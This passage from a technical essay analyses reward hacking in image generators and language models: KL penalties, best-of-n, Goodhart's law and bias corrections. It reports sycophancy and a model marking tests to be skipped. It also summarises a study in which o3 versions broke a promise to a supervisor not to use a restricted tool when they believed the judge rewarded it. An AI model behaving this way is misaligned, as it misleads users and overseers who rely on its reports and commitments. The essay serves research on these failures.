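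The loss of variety is harder to judge in creative work. Think and Instruct each won more than 97% of comparisons with the pretrained model's stories, as judged by a language model. But 16 of their stories had about as much variety as 2.6 completely different ones, compared with 6.9 for the pretrained model. RL-Zero kept almost all of the variety but won only about half of its comparisons. Even if Think is the better choice for a parent who wants one bedtime story, an editor who wants ideas for an anthology may need more variety than it offers.

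As with sycophancy, whether the loss of variety counts as reward hacking depends on the developer's goal. A narrower model may be what training should produce if the developer wants one good answer. But if the developer also wants a choice of good answers, the score can rise while the results get worse, even when the judge rates each answer correctly.

Variety can matter even when each person asks for only one answer, because a user who receives one reasonable view can't tell that nearly everyone else received it too. On PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested questions about values, the variety of Think's outputs fell by 78%.

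## Why does keeping pictures realistic or text fluent not prevent it?

The KL penalty keeps a tuned generator close to its reference model, which mostly produces realistic pictures or fluent text. This prevents a lot of nonsense, but does much less to prevent strong colour or flattery.

### What the penalty charges for

Write p_ref(x) for the probability of an output x under the reference model and s(x) for the judge's score. The exact solution used earlier for mode collapse then takes this form:

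p*(x) = p_ref(x) × e^(s(x)/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no model does better, start from the formula itself. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives s(x) = β log(p*(x)/p_ref(x)) + β log Z. If we put this in place of the score in the training objective, the p_ref terms cancel:

average score − β × KL(p ‖ p_ref) = β log Z − β × KL(p ‖ p*)

Here p is the trained model. Training can change only the last term on the right. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible trained model is p* itself. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) gives this derivation for image generators, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the same solution for language models.

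Only the factor p_ref(x) accounts for realism, and a high enough score can outweigh it. If vivid pictures are half as probable as natural ones under the reference model, a score 0.69β higher from the judge makes the two equally probable. If pictures of pure noise are a billion times less probable than natural ones, they must score 20.7β higher. At β = 0.04, these differences are 0.03 points for vivid pictures and 0.83 points for noise.

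### An example in which every output is plausible

Suppose a picture's quality depends on one feature x, such as the strength of its colour, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference model. The judge's score is x, but true quality is x − x²/2, so stronger colour improves the picture until x reaches 1 and worsens it after that.

The bell curve is proportional to e^(−x²/2). Multiplying it by e^(x/β) gives another bell curve of the same width, with mean m = 1/β. The average of x² is then m² + 1, so average true quality is m − (m² + 1)/2.

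| β | Average score | Average true quality | KL divergence | Reference outputs with x at or above the new average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 16% |
| 1/2 | 2 | −0.5 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 1/3 | 3 | −2 | 4.5 | 0.13% |

The score rises at every step. True quality improves at first, returns to its starting level at β = 1/2, and is much worse at β = 1/3. Yet one in 44 of the reference model's own outputs is at least as extreme as the average output at β = 1/2, so nobody who saw one such picture would have reason to call it unrealistic.

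### Why colour and flattery cost so little

The same calculation works for a feature that an answer either has or lacks. Suppose the reference model agrees with a user's false belief in 30% of its answers and corrects it in the rest, and the judge scores every agreeing answer 0.5 points higher. By the formula, the share of agreeing answers rises to 41% at β = 1, 54% at β = 0.5 and 76% at β = 0.25.

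The KL penalty for agreeing more often is small and bounded. If the reference model agrees 30% of the time, a model that always agrees but otherwise writes exactly as before has a KL divergence of log(1/0.3), or 1.2, from it. At β = 0.04, the penalty is about 0.05 points, a tenth of the judge's reward for agreement.

These numbers would apply equally well to an image generator if 30% of its pictures of flower markets were already vivid. Vivid photographs are still plausible and flattering replies are still fluent. The reference model already produces plenty of both, so training can make them more common without moving the model far from the reference.

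Shapira and colleagues prove a more general version. The change in the share of agreeing answers is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share before training, so training cannot amplify agreement in a model that never agrees with false beliefs. Otherwise, when the penalty is strong and the model moves only slightly, the share rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections and falls if they score lower. Strengthening the penalty further makes the change smaller but does not reverse it. In their experiments, score gaps between agreeing answers and corrections were common and shifted the models' behaviour in every configuration tested.

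### Choosing only from what the model already produces

Best-of-n doesn't prevent the problem either, even though it selects only from the unchanged reference model's outputs. In the colour example, the highest-scoring of five random draws has an average true quality of 0.26, above the original −0.5. That average falls to −0.73 with 100 draws and about −2.1 with 1,000.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. Human labels would have been too expensive, so a reward model with six billion parameters took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. The researchers then optimised answers against the small models and used the large one to measure true quality. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model,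 they found that two curves fitted the gain in true quality:

best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The numbers a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/2b and has vanished by d = a/b. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, so its success was a real prediction. (In the colour example, the gain over the untrained model is d × (√2 − d), which has the same form, though the example uses a KL penalty and not best-of-n.)

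Larger reward models and more data made the decline less severe. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested the effect of data again, using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The highest achievable gain grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. They raised M from 600 to 300,000, which increases √(log M) by only 40%. The pattern was the same for best-of-n and for reweighting answers by e^(s/β). More comparisons therefore help, but each further improvement takes many times more of them.

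Both experiments check one AI model's scores against another's, which they treat as correct. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) avoided this by using questions with known answers. It drew up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and used a reward model to choose one.

| Test | Highest accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
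| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

Performance on BigBench-Hard falls drastically without any change to the generator's weights. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also cites a proof that best-of-n leads to reward hacking when n is large.

### The exploits that realism does stop

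Some exploits do depend on leaving the reference model's usual range, and constraints work better against these. In the same experiments, Yu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on the generator's ordinary answers. They then lowered the score of any answer whose features the network predicted poorly. Accuracy at n = 512 rose from 71.5% to 81.1% on GSM8K and from 1.7% to 11.0% on BigBench-Hard. Many of the harmful selections were therefore unusual answers, even though the generator had produced them.

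Image generators have a similar problem with their starting noise. *Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment* (2026) warns that searching for high-scoring noise leads to reward hacking and worse pictures if the search ignores the bell curve the noise normally comes from. The generator never learned to handle such noise. In *Noise Hypernetworks*, Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025) therefore apply the KL penalty to the noise and leave the generator's weights frozen. As measured by KL divergence, the distribution of pictures then can't drift further than the distribution of noise does.

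However, the ideal result is still p*, because reweighting the noise by e^(s/β) reweights the resulting pictures in the same way. The pictures therefore shift just as much toward content the judge scores higher. When Abdel Magid and colleagues adjusted starting noise to raise the HPS score, portraits of Black doctors turned into portraits of White doctors, which are just as realistic.

Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026), deal with exploits that come from the judge's gradient. They compare reward hacking to an adversarial attack, in which tiny changes to a picture's pixels greatly alter a network's output but mean nothing to a person. Before each update, they move the picture a very short distance in the direction that lowers the score fastest, then train the generator to raise the score of the moved picture. They do the same with the generator's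 weights. If a score depends on a delicate pattern of pixels, it drops sharply when the picture is moved, so training no longer rewards that pattern.

Invented scores show what this can and can't remove:

| Picture | Score | Score after the small step |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Natural, with a hidden pixel pattern | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Oversaturated | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Ordinary training would favour the hidden pattern, but training with the extra step favours the oversaturated picture. The step is also too short to undo strong colour. Kim and Sim set its length to 0.01. If it works as their formula is written, it typically changes each of the 786,432 numbers in a 512-by-512 colour picture by about 0.00001.

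Kim and Sim's results are good evidence that smoothing the gradient makes training more reliable. Untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a PickScore of 20.55 on one set of prompts. Training it on HPSv2 with AlignProp, a gradient method like DRaFT, raised the HPS score but lowered PickScore to 20.21. With smoothing, PickScore rose to 21.53 and the HPS score rose much further, from 24.93 to 32.02. Their examples also show fewer malformed bodies and less distorted text. In a study with 17 people, the smoothed versions won 57% to 65% of comparisons on appearance and 57% to 68% on match with the prompt, although the researchers say the study was too small to be conclusive.

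The link to pixel-level exploits is less direct. During one training run, PickScore and ImageReward tended to be lower when the HPS score was more sensitive to small changes, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. Both trends could be due to how long the model had been trained.

The paper has almost no evidence on semantic exploits. Kim and Sim did not measure saturation, gloss or variety. PickScore and ImageReward can't replace those measurements, because both scores also rose in Wang and colleagues' HPSv2 run, which oversaturated the pictures. Smoothing also doesn't reliably keep pictures close to the originals. The supplement to *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* reports FID, which measures the distance between the tuned and untuned models' pictures. Smoothing reduced FID from 76 to 49 for ReFL but increased it slightly, from 89 to 93, for another method, DRTune.

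A KL penalty can fail to prevent even nonsense if the judge sometimes makes enormous mistakes. Suppose one output in a million gets a mistaken score of 10,000. A model that produces such outputs 1% of the time gains 100 points on average, but its KL divergence from the original model is only 0.08. True quality hardly changes, because the other 99% of outputs are the same as before. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can happen when the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that errors become rare only slowly as they get larger. The reward models they measured appeared to have light-tailed errors. For such errors, they show that weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit, but this cannot happen where quality has a maximum, as in the colour example, where no output is better than 0.5.

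### What a stronger penalty costs

One could object that all these examples set the KL penalty too low. In the colour example, any β above 1/2 leaves the model better than it was before training. More generally, Pinsker's inequality guarantees that the probability of any feature changes by at most √(KL/2). If a developer keeps the KL divergence at or below 0.02, a model that agreed with false beliefs 30% of the time before training will do so at most 40% of the time afterwards.

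This reply is correct, but the limit applies equally to improvements. A model that answered 30% of questions correctly could not exceed 40% either. Larger improvements need a looser limit. Zhang and Liu's image generator went from 16% to 94% success in placing objects correctly, which requires an average KL divergence of at least 1.5. A limit that loose would also let a language model go from agreeing 30% of the time to always agreeing, which requires only 1.2. The models and tasks differ, but the arithmetic shows that no single limit on distance can separate a useful change from a harmful one.

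Experiments on language models support the same conclusion. Gao and colleagues found that true quality depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, not on the penalty's strength, so adding the penalty was like stopping training early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. The small gain from a well-chosen penalty in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment fits this account. To stop at the right point, a developer also has to know where true quality peaks, and can't tell this from the judge's score because it keeps rising after the peak.

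Some methods also weaken the penalty by periodically replacing the reference model with the latest trained version. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) points out that the effect of the score can then accumulate. In the colour example, three rounds at β = 1 move the average from 0 to 1, then 2, then 3. The model after each round has a KL divergence of only 0.5 from the previous one, but the final model is the same as the one trained at β = 1/3, with a true quality of −2.

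Yu and colleagues make a related objection, that distance limits penalise all unusual answers equally, whether or not the judge is likely to be wrong about them. An unusual answer may be better than the model's ordinary ones. GARDO's selective KL penalty, which applies to only some pictures, is meant to avoid this problem in image generators.

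## Is it one general pattern, and where does the comparison fail?

Saturated colour and lettering in images, and padding and flattery in text, could all have the same explanation. On this view, if developers optimise a model hard enough against any imperfect judge, its outputs move towards whatever the judge overvalues.

Taken literally, the claim is false, because some imperfect judges do no harm. Suppose a judge gives every picture half the score that people would. It undervalues the best pictures most, yet it ranks every pair correctly, so training still moves the generator towards the pictures people like. "Overvalue" therefore has to mean that the judge gives a feature enough extra credit, compared with people, to change which of two outputs scores higher.

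### Who holds it, and why

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang and colleagues, gives the fullest statement of the general pattern, the "Proxy Compression Hypothesis". What people want from an output depends on many things, such as truth, tone and safety, and a judge compresses them all into one number. Very different outputs, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument, can therefore get the same score. Strong training finds the outputs that get a high score most easily. The survey calls the surface traits that still count after the compression "survivor features", and its examples include both wordiness and high-contrast image artefacts.

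Besides compression and strong training, the hypothesis has a third part: the judge and the generator adapt to each other and end up with the same blind spots. This mutual adaptation can't be necessary for reward hacking, because HPS did not change while Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro on it, and the pictures still became oversaturated. The survey also attributes reward hacking in image generators partly to judges that stay fixed while the generator keeps learning. The hypothesis organises published results and did not come from an experiment.

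A popular version of the thesis compares tuned generators with televisions in a shop. Customers who see several sets side by side tend to choose the brightest, so shops turn up the colour, although few people would want to watch every film that way. Raters also compare pictures with each other, and nobody asks them whether they would like all pictures to be so vivid. People who make this comparison mostly rely on looking at pictures from older and newer generators, which also differ in training data and design. They also trace the problem to the question developers ask raters, whereas the survey traces it to what is lost between human wishes and the score.

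### What the inevitability proof shows

Jena and colleagues offer the most formal support by proving that reward hacking is inevitable without some form of restraint. As in the earlier example with three pictures, moving probability from a lower-scoring picture to the top-scoring one always raises the average score.

The proof rests on three assumptions:

- The generator can represent any distribution of pictures.
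- Training maximises the average score, with no penalty for straying.
- The top score belongs to isolated pictures, not to a whole range of them.

Real generators don't meet the first assumption, but Jena and colleagues still saw a severe loss of variety when they trained only a small set of added weights. The second assumption fails whenever developers use a KL penalty. The third fails when the reward comes from an object detector, because it gives the highest score to many different pictures.

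Earlier researchers tried to stop the pictures from collapsing by randomly switching off parts of the judge during training, at rates above 95%, but this failed. The proof also explains why. Jena and colleagues point out that the average of these partial judges is itself a judge, with its own highest-scoring picture.

This collapse would happen even with a perfect judge, so the proof supports only half of the thesis. Unlimited optimisation leads to the output the judge scores highest, but whether people would also like that output depends on the judge.

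### Sorting the failures by source

If one pattern explained all the failures, those that look alike should have the same cause. The table sorts the main failures by their most likely cause. The sorting is an interpretation of the experiments, and some placements are uncertain.

| Source of the fault | In pictures | In text | Would a perfect predictor of raters' choices remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
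| Raters' own choices favour it | Compromises between opposed tastes | Agreement with the user, and perhaps conventional wording | No |
| The judge mispredicts raters or misreads the output | Numbers written above the animals, malformed letters that OCR software accepts, probably oversaturated colour | Jargon, vague claims, empty openings that a grader marks as correct | Yes |
| The score covers only part of the goal | The right shop name in front of a blurred street | Long checklist answers that contain more errors | Yes, if raters judge the whole output |
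| The optimiser narrows the choice | Near-identical layouts that all earn full marks | Loss of valid answers that would score equally well, shown mainly in theory | No |

On this reading, saturated colour and padded answers have different causes, because HPS scores don't match what people like, while a medical checklist leaves out much of what makes an answer good. Lettering and sycophancy are also in different rows of the table. Only sameness has a shared source in image generators and language models, and even there, most of Olmo 3's loss of variety happened before any judge scored its answers.

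The placement of colour is the least certain. In none of the experiments described so far did researchers raise a picture's saturation step by step, keep everything else the same, and ask people to choose between the versions. If people chose the more vivid version every time, as in the television story, colour would belong in the first row, next to sycophancy.

Some of the same symptoms appear without a judge during training, and the thesis does not explain these cases. Classifier-free guidance saturates pictures by itself, and filtering the training pictures can produce waxy skin.

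A judge's accuracy doesn't settle where a fault belongs. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often four image judges picked the picture that people preferred. CLIP scored 60.3% and HPS 72.9%, while two newer judges, ICT and HP, scored 87.6% and 88.5%. ICT and one of the two test sets come from the same earlier paper, which may inflate its score. Ba and colleagues suggest that weak judges are easier to exploit because they reward superficial features.

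Their own experiment suggests a different explanation for CLIP. After 400 steps of training on CLIP alone, the CLIP score rose by 7.3% and ICT, which they also treat as a measure of match with the prompt, rose by 6.2%. The two preference scores, HPS and HP, fell by 2.8% and 4.4%. If ICT is accurate, the pictures matched their prompts better but got worse in ways that CLIP was never meant to measure. CLIP's low accuracy would then be partly due to its measuring only the match with the prompt, and more examples of matching captions would not help.

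### Does the thesis predict anything?

It is easy to say what a reward model "overvalues" only after the model trained on it has drifted. When FLUX.1-dev drifted towards dark pictures, we could say that UnifiedReward overvalued darkness, but if the pictures had turned pale, we could just as easily have said that it overvalued paleness. Knowing a flaw in advance isn't enough to predict the drift either, since the HPS runs produced no reported lettering despite CLIP's tendency to overvalue it.

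A more precise version can make predictions that might turn out wrong. In the exact solution for training with a KL penalty, lowering β gives the score more influence. Write t for 1/β, s for the score and f for any feature we can measure, such as saturation. Differentiating the average of f gives

rate of change of average f, as t grows = average of (f × s) − (average of f) × (average of s)

The right-hand side is the covariance between the feature and the score among the model's current outputs, which is positive when outputs with more of the feature tend to score higher. Before training on HPS, a developer could generate a few thousand pictures and check whether the more saturated ones score higher for the same prompt. If they do, training should increase saturation at first. This prediction may not hold for long, because the covariance changes as the outputs change and a real network only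 approximates the exact solution. Shapira and colleagues' result for agreement with false beliefs is this rule applied to a feature that an answer either has or lacks.

The formula also shows when training does harm. The score is the sum of true quality and the judge's error, which is positive when the judge scores too high. The table gives two invented cases, with changes per unit of t at the start of training.

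| | Quality and error unrelated, both with a standard deviation of 1 | Error with a standard deviation of 2, correlated at −0.8 with quality |
|---|---|---|
| Change in average quality | +1 | −0.6 |
| Change in average error | +1 | +2.4 |
| Change in average score | +2 | +1.8 |

The score rises almost equally fast in both cases, so a developer who watches only the score can't tell them apart. In the first case half the gain is real, while in the second, training makes the outputs worse from the start. Quality can fall only if the judge's errors vary more than quality does and tend to be largest on the worse outputs.

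Ba and colleagues propose a different condition for harm, based on the highest score a good picture can reach. This ceiling varies from prompt to prompt. They generated 50 pictures for each of 20 prompts and found widely different score ranges. Once a picture of a foggy street is as good as such a picture can be, further training can raise its score only through exploits. They blame the use of one target score for all prompts, but in the loss they describe, the target is a constant that has no effect on the gradient. The problem would instead be that training has no stopping signal. Either way, exploits should appear first on prompts with low ceilings, which an experiment could test.

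### Four versions of Goodhart's law

Discussions of the thesis often cite Goodhart's law, the observation by the economist Charles Goodhart that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms:

- Regressional: a high score partly reflects noise, so quality rises less than the score. If quality and noise vary equally and independently along bell curves, an output that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better.
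- Extremal: strong selection reaches outputs for which the old relationship no longer holds. A judge that learned a straight line from mildly coloured pictures fails in this way on vivid ones.
- Causal: someone changes the measure without changing what it measured, like a teacher who raises grades without teaching anything. Writing "six" above eight turtles is similar.
- Adversarial: another agent with goals of its own exploits the measure, as in the story of colonial officials who paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them.

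Manheim and Garrabrant say the regressional mechanism is unavoidable, but in their simple model, selecting for a high score still improves quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) cautions that the extremal mechanism can bring a sharp change with little or no warning.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that any definition of Goodhart's law that includes the regressional kind is also very broad. The second objection matters here because, if the law covers both a gain that is smaller than it looks and a collapse in quality, a developer can't use it to predict which will happen.

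The size of the judge's rarest errors also matters. Kwa and colleagues consider keeping every output that scores above a threshold, then raising the threshold. If the errors are independent of quality and heavy-tailed enough, the average quality of the kept outputs eventually falls back to the average for all outputs, because nearly all of those kept passed because of a huge error. If the errors are independent but light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps rising.

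*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak version of the law, in which too much optimisation is useless, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that which version applies depends on how the discrepancy between measure and goal is distributed in its tail. In Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tailed case, too much optimisation is useless but not harmful, since quality ends up no worse than before.

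Kwa and colleagues admit that real errors are probably not independent of quality. In the checklist answers, for example, the additions that earned points came with more factual mistakes. Harm is therefore possible even when the errors have light tails. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formalisation that does not assume independence.

### Where pictures and text differ

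Even where a fault has the same source, the medium affects how training finds it and how people notice it. For example, gradients can pass directly from an image judge to the generator, a route that text lacks. Jena and colleagues say that training this way takes far fewer samples than policy-gradient training.

Kwa and colleagues searched over tokens for text that scored highly with Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model. After 1,000 rounds, the best text scored 2.24, compared with about 0.33 for a language model's ordinary output. This text was so improbable that a model producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the original model, and its average score would rise by only 0.02 points. Meaningless exploits are still possible in text, since a stronger search might do better and some graders accept a single colon as a correct answer.

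Gradients probably matter less for semantic exploits, because the turtle lettering and FLUX.1-dev's oversaturated colour both appeared in training that used the judge's scores but not its gradients.

People can also spot many visual faults within seconds, such as eight turtles instead of six, or a body with a bear's head. A false statement in fluent prose may show no sign of being false, so a reader has to know the subject or look it up. This advantage of images is smaller early in training, because the first damaged pictures differ only slightly from normal ones, according to Ba and colleagues. They add that training is hard to recover once the signs are obvious. Sameness, in pictures or in text, can only be seen by comparing several outputs.

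Text has a different advantage in that a program can check the answers to some tasks. Because every problem had a known solution, Yu and colleagues could show that best-of-n selection made a language model worse at school mathematics. Researchers who study pictures have to rely on people or on another judge, which may have its own flaws. Programs can count objects or read a sign in a picture, but these checks cover only part of what people want from it. Checkable answers don't eliminate reward hacking in text, though. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that rewarding only the final answer encourages models to guess and then make up the reasoning.

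Sycophancy also differs from the visual exploits because the answer that earns the reward depends on who is asking. Suppose 100 people ask whether working from home is better than working in an office, and half of them hope to hear yes. A model that answers at random says yes about 50 times. A perfectly sycophantic model also says yes 50 times, but only to the people who hoped for it, so counting the answers would not distinguish the two models. Average saturation does rise if training makes every picture more vivid, whoever asked for it. Most image judges are given only the picture and the prompt, so their scores can't depend on the user unless the prompt reveals something about that person.

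### Models that consider what the judge wants

All the exploits described so far could arise in a model that has no representation of a judge. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for models that do represent one. It calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that the model represents its judge and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the judge rewards.

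Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, gives the example of a coding model that has learned to mark difficult tests to be skipped. Such a model exploits its reward but may never reason about it. A reward-seeking model can behave well as long as the judge rewards good behaviour. In one example, a user asked for an odd number, but stray data in the prompt showed a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about this and answered 4.

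Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows the judge and one that follows its developer do the same thing whenever the two agree. Højmark and colleagues therefore made them disagree:

1. They wrote synthetic articles, papers and textbooks in which the judge rewards one coding style and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on a set with the preferences reversed.
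3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used the first style.

If the first copy uses that style in 70% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the judge's favour. A model that follows the leadership would have a negative gap. The researchers put the claims into training rather than the prompt because a model might not treat a prompted claim as true, or might treat it as a test.

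They applied the method to several versions of OpenAI's o3 language model, saved during reinforcement learning. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the work without the tool. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents: the judge rewards finishing the task | Documents: the judge rewards honesty | Gap |
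|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The trend was similar for coding style. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the judge's favour tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. This makes it unlikely that the later versions had just become better at learning from documents.

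Training a model to exploit its rewards had a similar effect. The open model gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 33 points, while a version that Redwood Research had trained this way had a gap of 86. The same kind of training changed Kimi K2.5 far less.

The o3 results come from versions with no safety training, so they don't show how the released model behaved. An earlier blog post, quoted in a comment on *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, reports that reasoning about reward also increased when researchers gave safety-trained models further capabilities training, though they had not studied this in depth.

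Højmark and colleagues tested only language models, so their results don't show whether image generators have a counterpart, and the image experiments can be explained without one. Black and colleagues' generator produced lettering because pictures with lettering had scored well and training made them more likely. The generator didn't need a representation of LLaVA to do this, so it is more like the model that skips difficult tests.

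Wang and colleagues' survey blurs this distinction. It describes generators of 3D objects that put a front face on every side because the judge is shown only flat views. The survey groups this with exploits in which a model recognises its judge as something to manipulate, and says the generator reverse-engineers the judge's blind spots. But a face that scores well from the front will also score well from every other side, and training can reinforce the repeated faces without the generator recognising that there is a judge.

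An ordinary diffusion model learns from captioned pictures and has no obvious way to learn from a written claim about its judge. The document method might work on a model like Janus-Pro, which can read text as well as generate images, or on a system in which a language model rewrites the user's prompt before passing it to an image generator. One copy of the model would learn that the judge rewards vivid colour while users prefer muted colour, and another copy would learn the reverse. If the first copy then produced more saturated pictures than the second from the same prompts, that would be evidence of reward-seeking, although in the prompt-rewriting system the reward-seeking would be in the language model.

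## Which repairs for text could help image generators?

Text judges often overvalue length, jargon or confidence, and researchers have developed several ways to correct them. Most need only a measurement of the unwanted feature, or examples that differ in it. Both are easy to get for saturation, because a program can measure and change it exactly. Yet no published image judge seems to control for saturation in the way some text judges control for length. The closest experiments deal with attractive faces, glossy surfaces and small random changes of colour.

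### Subtracting the feature from the score

The simplest correction charges for every extra word:

corrected score = judge's score − λ × length

The number λ sets the size of the penalty for length. An image version would penalise saturation instead. In the earlier invented example, people's approval of saturation s was 10s − 20s² and the judge's score was 0.4 + 4s. Subtracting 4s gives every picture a score of 0.4, so training no longer favours oversaturated colour. But people's approval rises from 0.8 to 1.25 as saturation goes from 0.10 to 0.25, while the corrected score stays at 0.4. Subtracting 6s would be worse, because grey pictures would then score highest.

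Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested this kind of correction on portraits. They first asked 47 people to rank faces that were supposedly all AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Between two real photographs, people tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, even when the instructions mentioned only image quality. The researchers then corrected the scores of four preference judges:

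new score = old score + b × attractiveness + c

A vision network estimated the attractiveness. The researchers fitted the numbers b and c on 1,000 pictures from one generator, so that the new score would carry as little information as possible about attractiveness while staying close to the old score. They then tested b and c on 9,000 more pictures. For HPSv3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between score and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09.

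This test used finished pictures, so it doesn't show what a generator would learn from the corrected score. In training, a generator could exploit mistakes in the network that estimates attractiveness. Correcting for saturation would avoid that risk because saturation has an exact formula.

A correction can also fail because it pools different prompts. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tested a published method that fits a curve of score against length to answers from many prompts. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, the method reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five models now favoured shorter answers, and in three cases the correlation was stronger than before the correction. The correlation within a prompt is the one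 that matters, because best-of-n and GRPO compare outputs for the same prompt. With one reward model, best-of-n accuracy on school mathematics fell by 3.6 points.

The same caution applies to colour, so a saturation correction should be based on comparisons between pictures made from the same prompt. Mannering and colleagues' correlations combine different prompts, so their correction still needs to be checked on pictures that share a prompt.

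Another image method subtracts a second score instead of a measured feature. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores each picture twice with HPSv2.1, first with words for a wanted quality, such as "realistic", added to the prompt, then with words for an unwanted one. It trains on the difference between the two scores. If an oversaturated picture scored 0.34 and then 0.33, the difference would be 0.01. A natural picture that scored 0.31 and then 0.26 would have a lower first score but a larger difference, 0.05, so the method would favour it. A bonus for colour cancels out only if it is about equally large with both prompts.

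They trained FLUX.1-dev this way and had annotators rate pictures for 500 prompts. The table shows how often the rating was "excellent".

| Version | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall | HPS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% | 0.289 |
| Similar training with the ordinary score | 5.9% | 8.7% | 3.9% | 0.294 |
| Trained on the difference | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% | 0.289 |

A developer who watched only the HPS score would have concluded that training on the difference achieved nothing. The subtraction may not explain the whole improvement, because this version also applied the reward and the penalty at different denoising steps. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) had already used contrasting prompts to calibrate image judges.

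### A separate output for length

ODIN, a 2024 method for language models, separates length from quality inside the reward model. Two output layers take the same internal features as input. Training pushes one output to track length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, and reinforcement learning then uses only the second. A model that scores images could have an extra output for saturation, but this seems to be only a proposal so far.

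The nearest published attempt changes the reward model's training pictures instead. When Ban and colleagues trained their reward model on Arena votes, they randomly changed the brightness, contrast and saturation of every picture by up to 5%, to make the scores less sensitive to such details. A saturation of 0.20 would then vary between about 0.19 and 0.21. This could train the reward model to ignore the kind of tiny differences GRPO can amplify, but probably not the difference between a natural picture and an oversaturated one. Their ablations vary other parts of the method, so the effect of the colour changes is unknown.

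### Adjusting for style when comparing models

Developers can also leave the judge alone and correct the ranking of models. Length-controlled AlpacaEval does this for length, and the style control on Arena's chatbot leaderboard does it for length and formatting. In simplified form, both add a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + g × d))

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models, d is the difference in length between their answers, and g is the effect of length on votes. Suppose A wins 65% of comparisons and its longer answers contribute 0.4 to its advantage. Setting d to zero removes the 0.4 and lowers A's win rate to 55%. This makes the ranking fairer but doesn't change the reward that models learn from.

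Image leaderboards may need a similar adjustment. Mannering and colleagues used their participants' choices to simulate a leaderboard with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. Attractive AI-generated faces led less attractive real photographs by about 124 points, equivalent to winning 67% of comparisons. When they selected real photographs that were more attractive than the AI-generated faces, the photographs led by about 12 points. The participants rated attractiveness after ranking the pictures, so ranking a face highly may have made it seem more attractive.

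Adding saturation or attractiveness to an image leaderboard's formula seems to be only a proposal. Some evidence supports changing the question voters answer, since the preference for attractive faces was weaker when the instructions were about image quality instead of aesthetic preference.

### Training on pairs that differ in one feature

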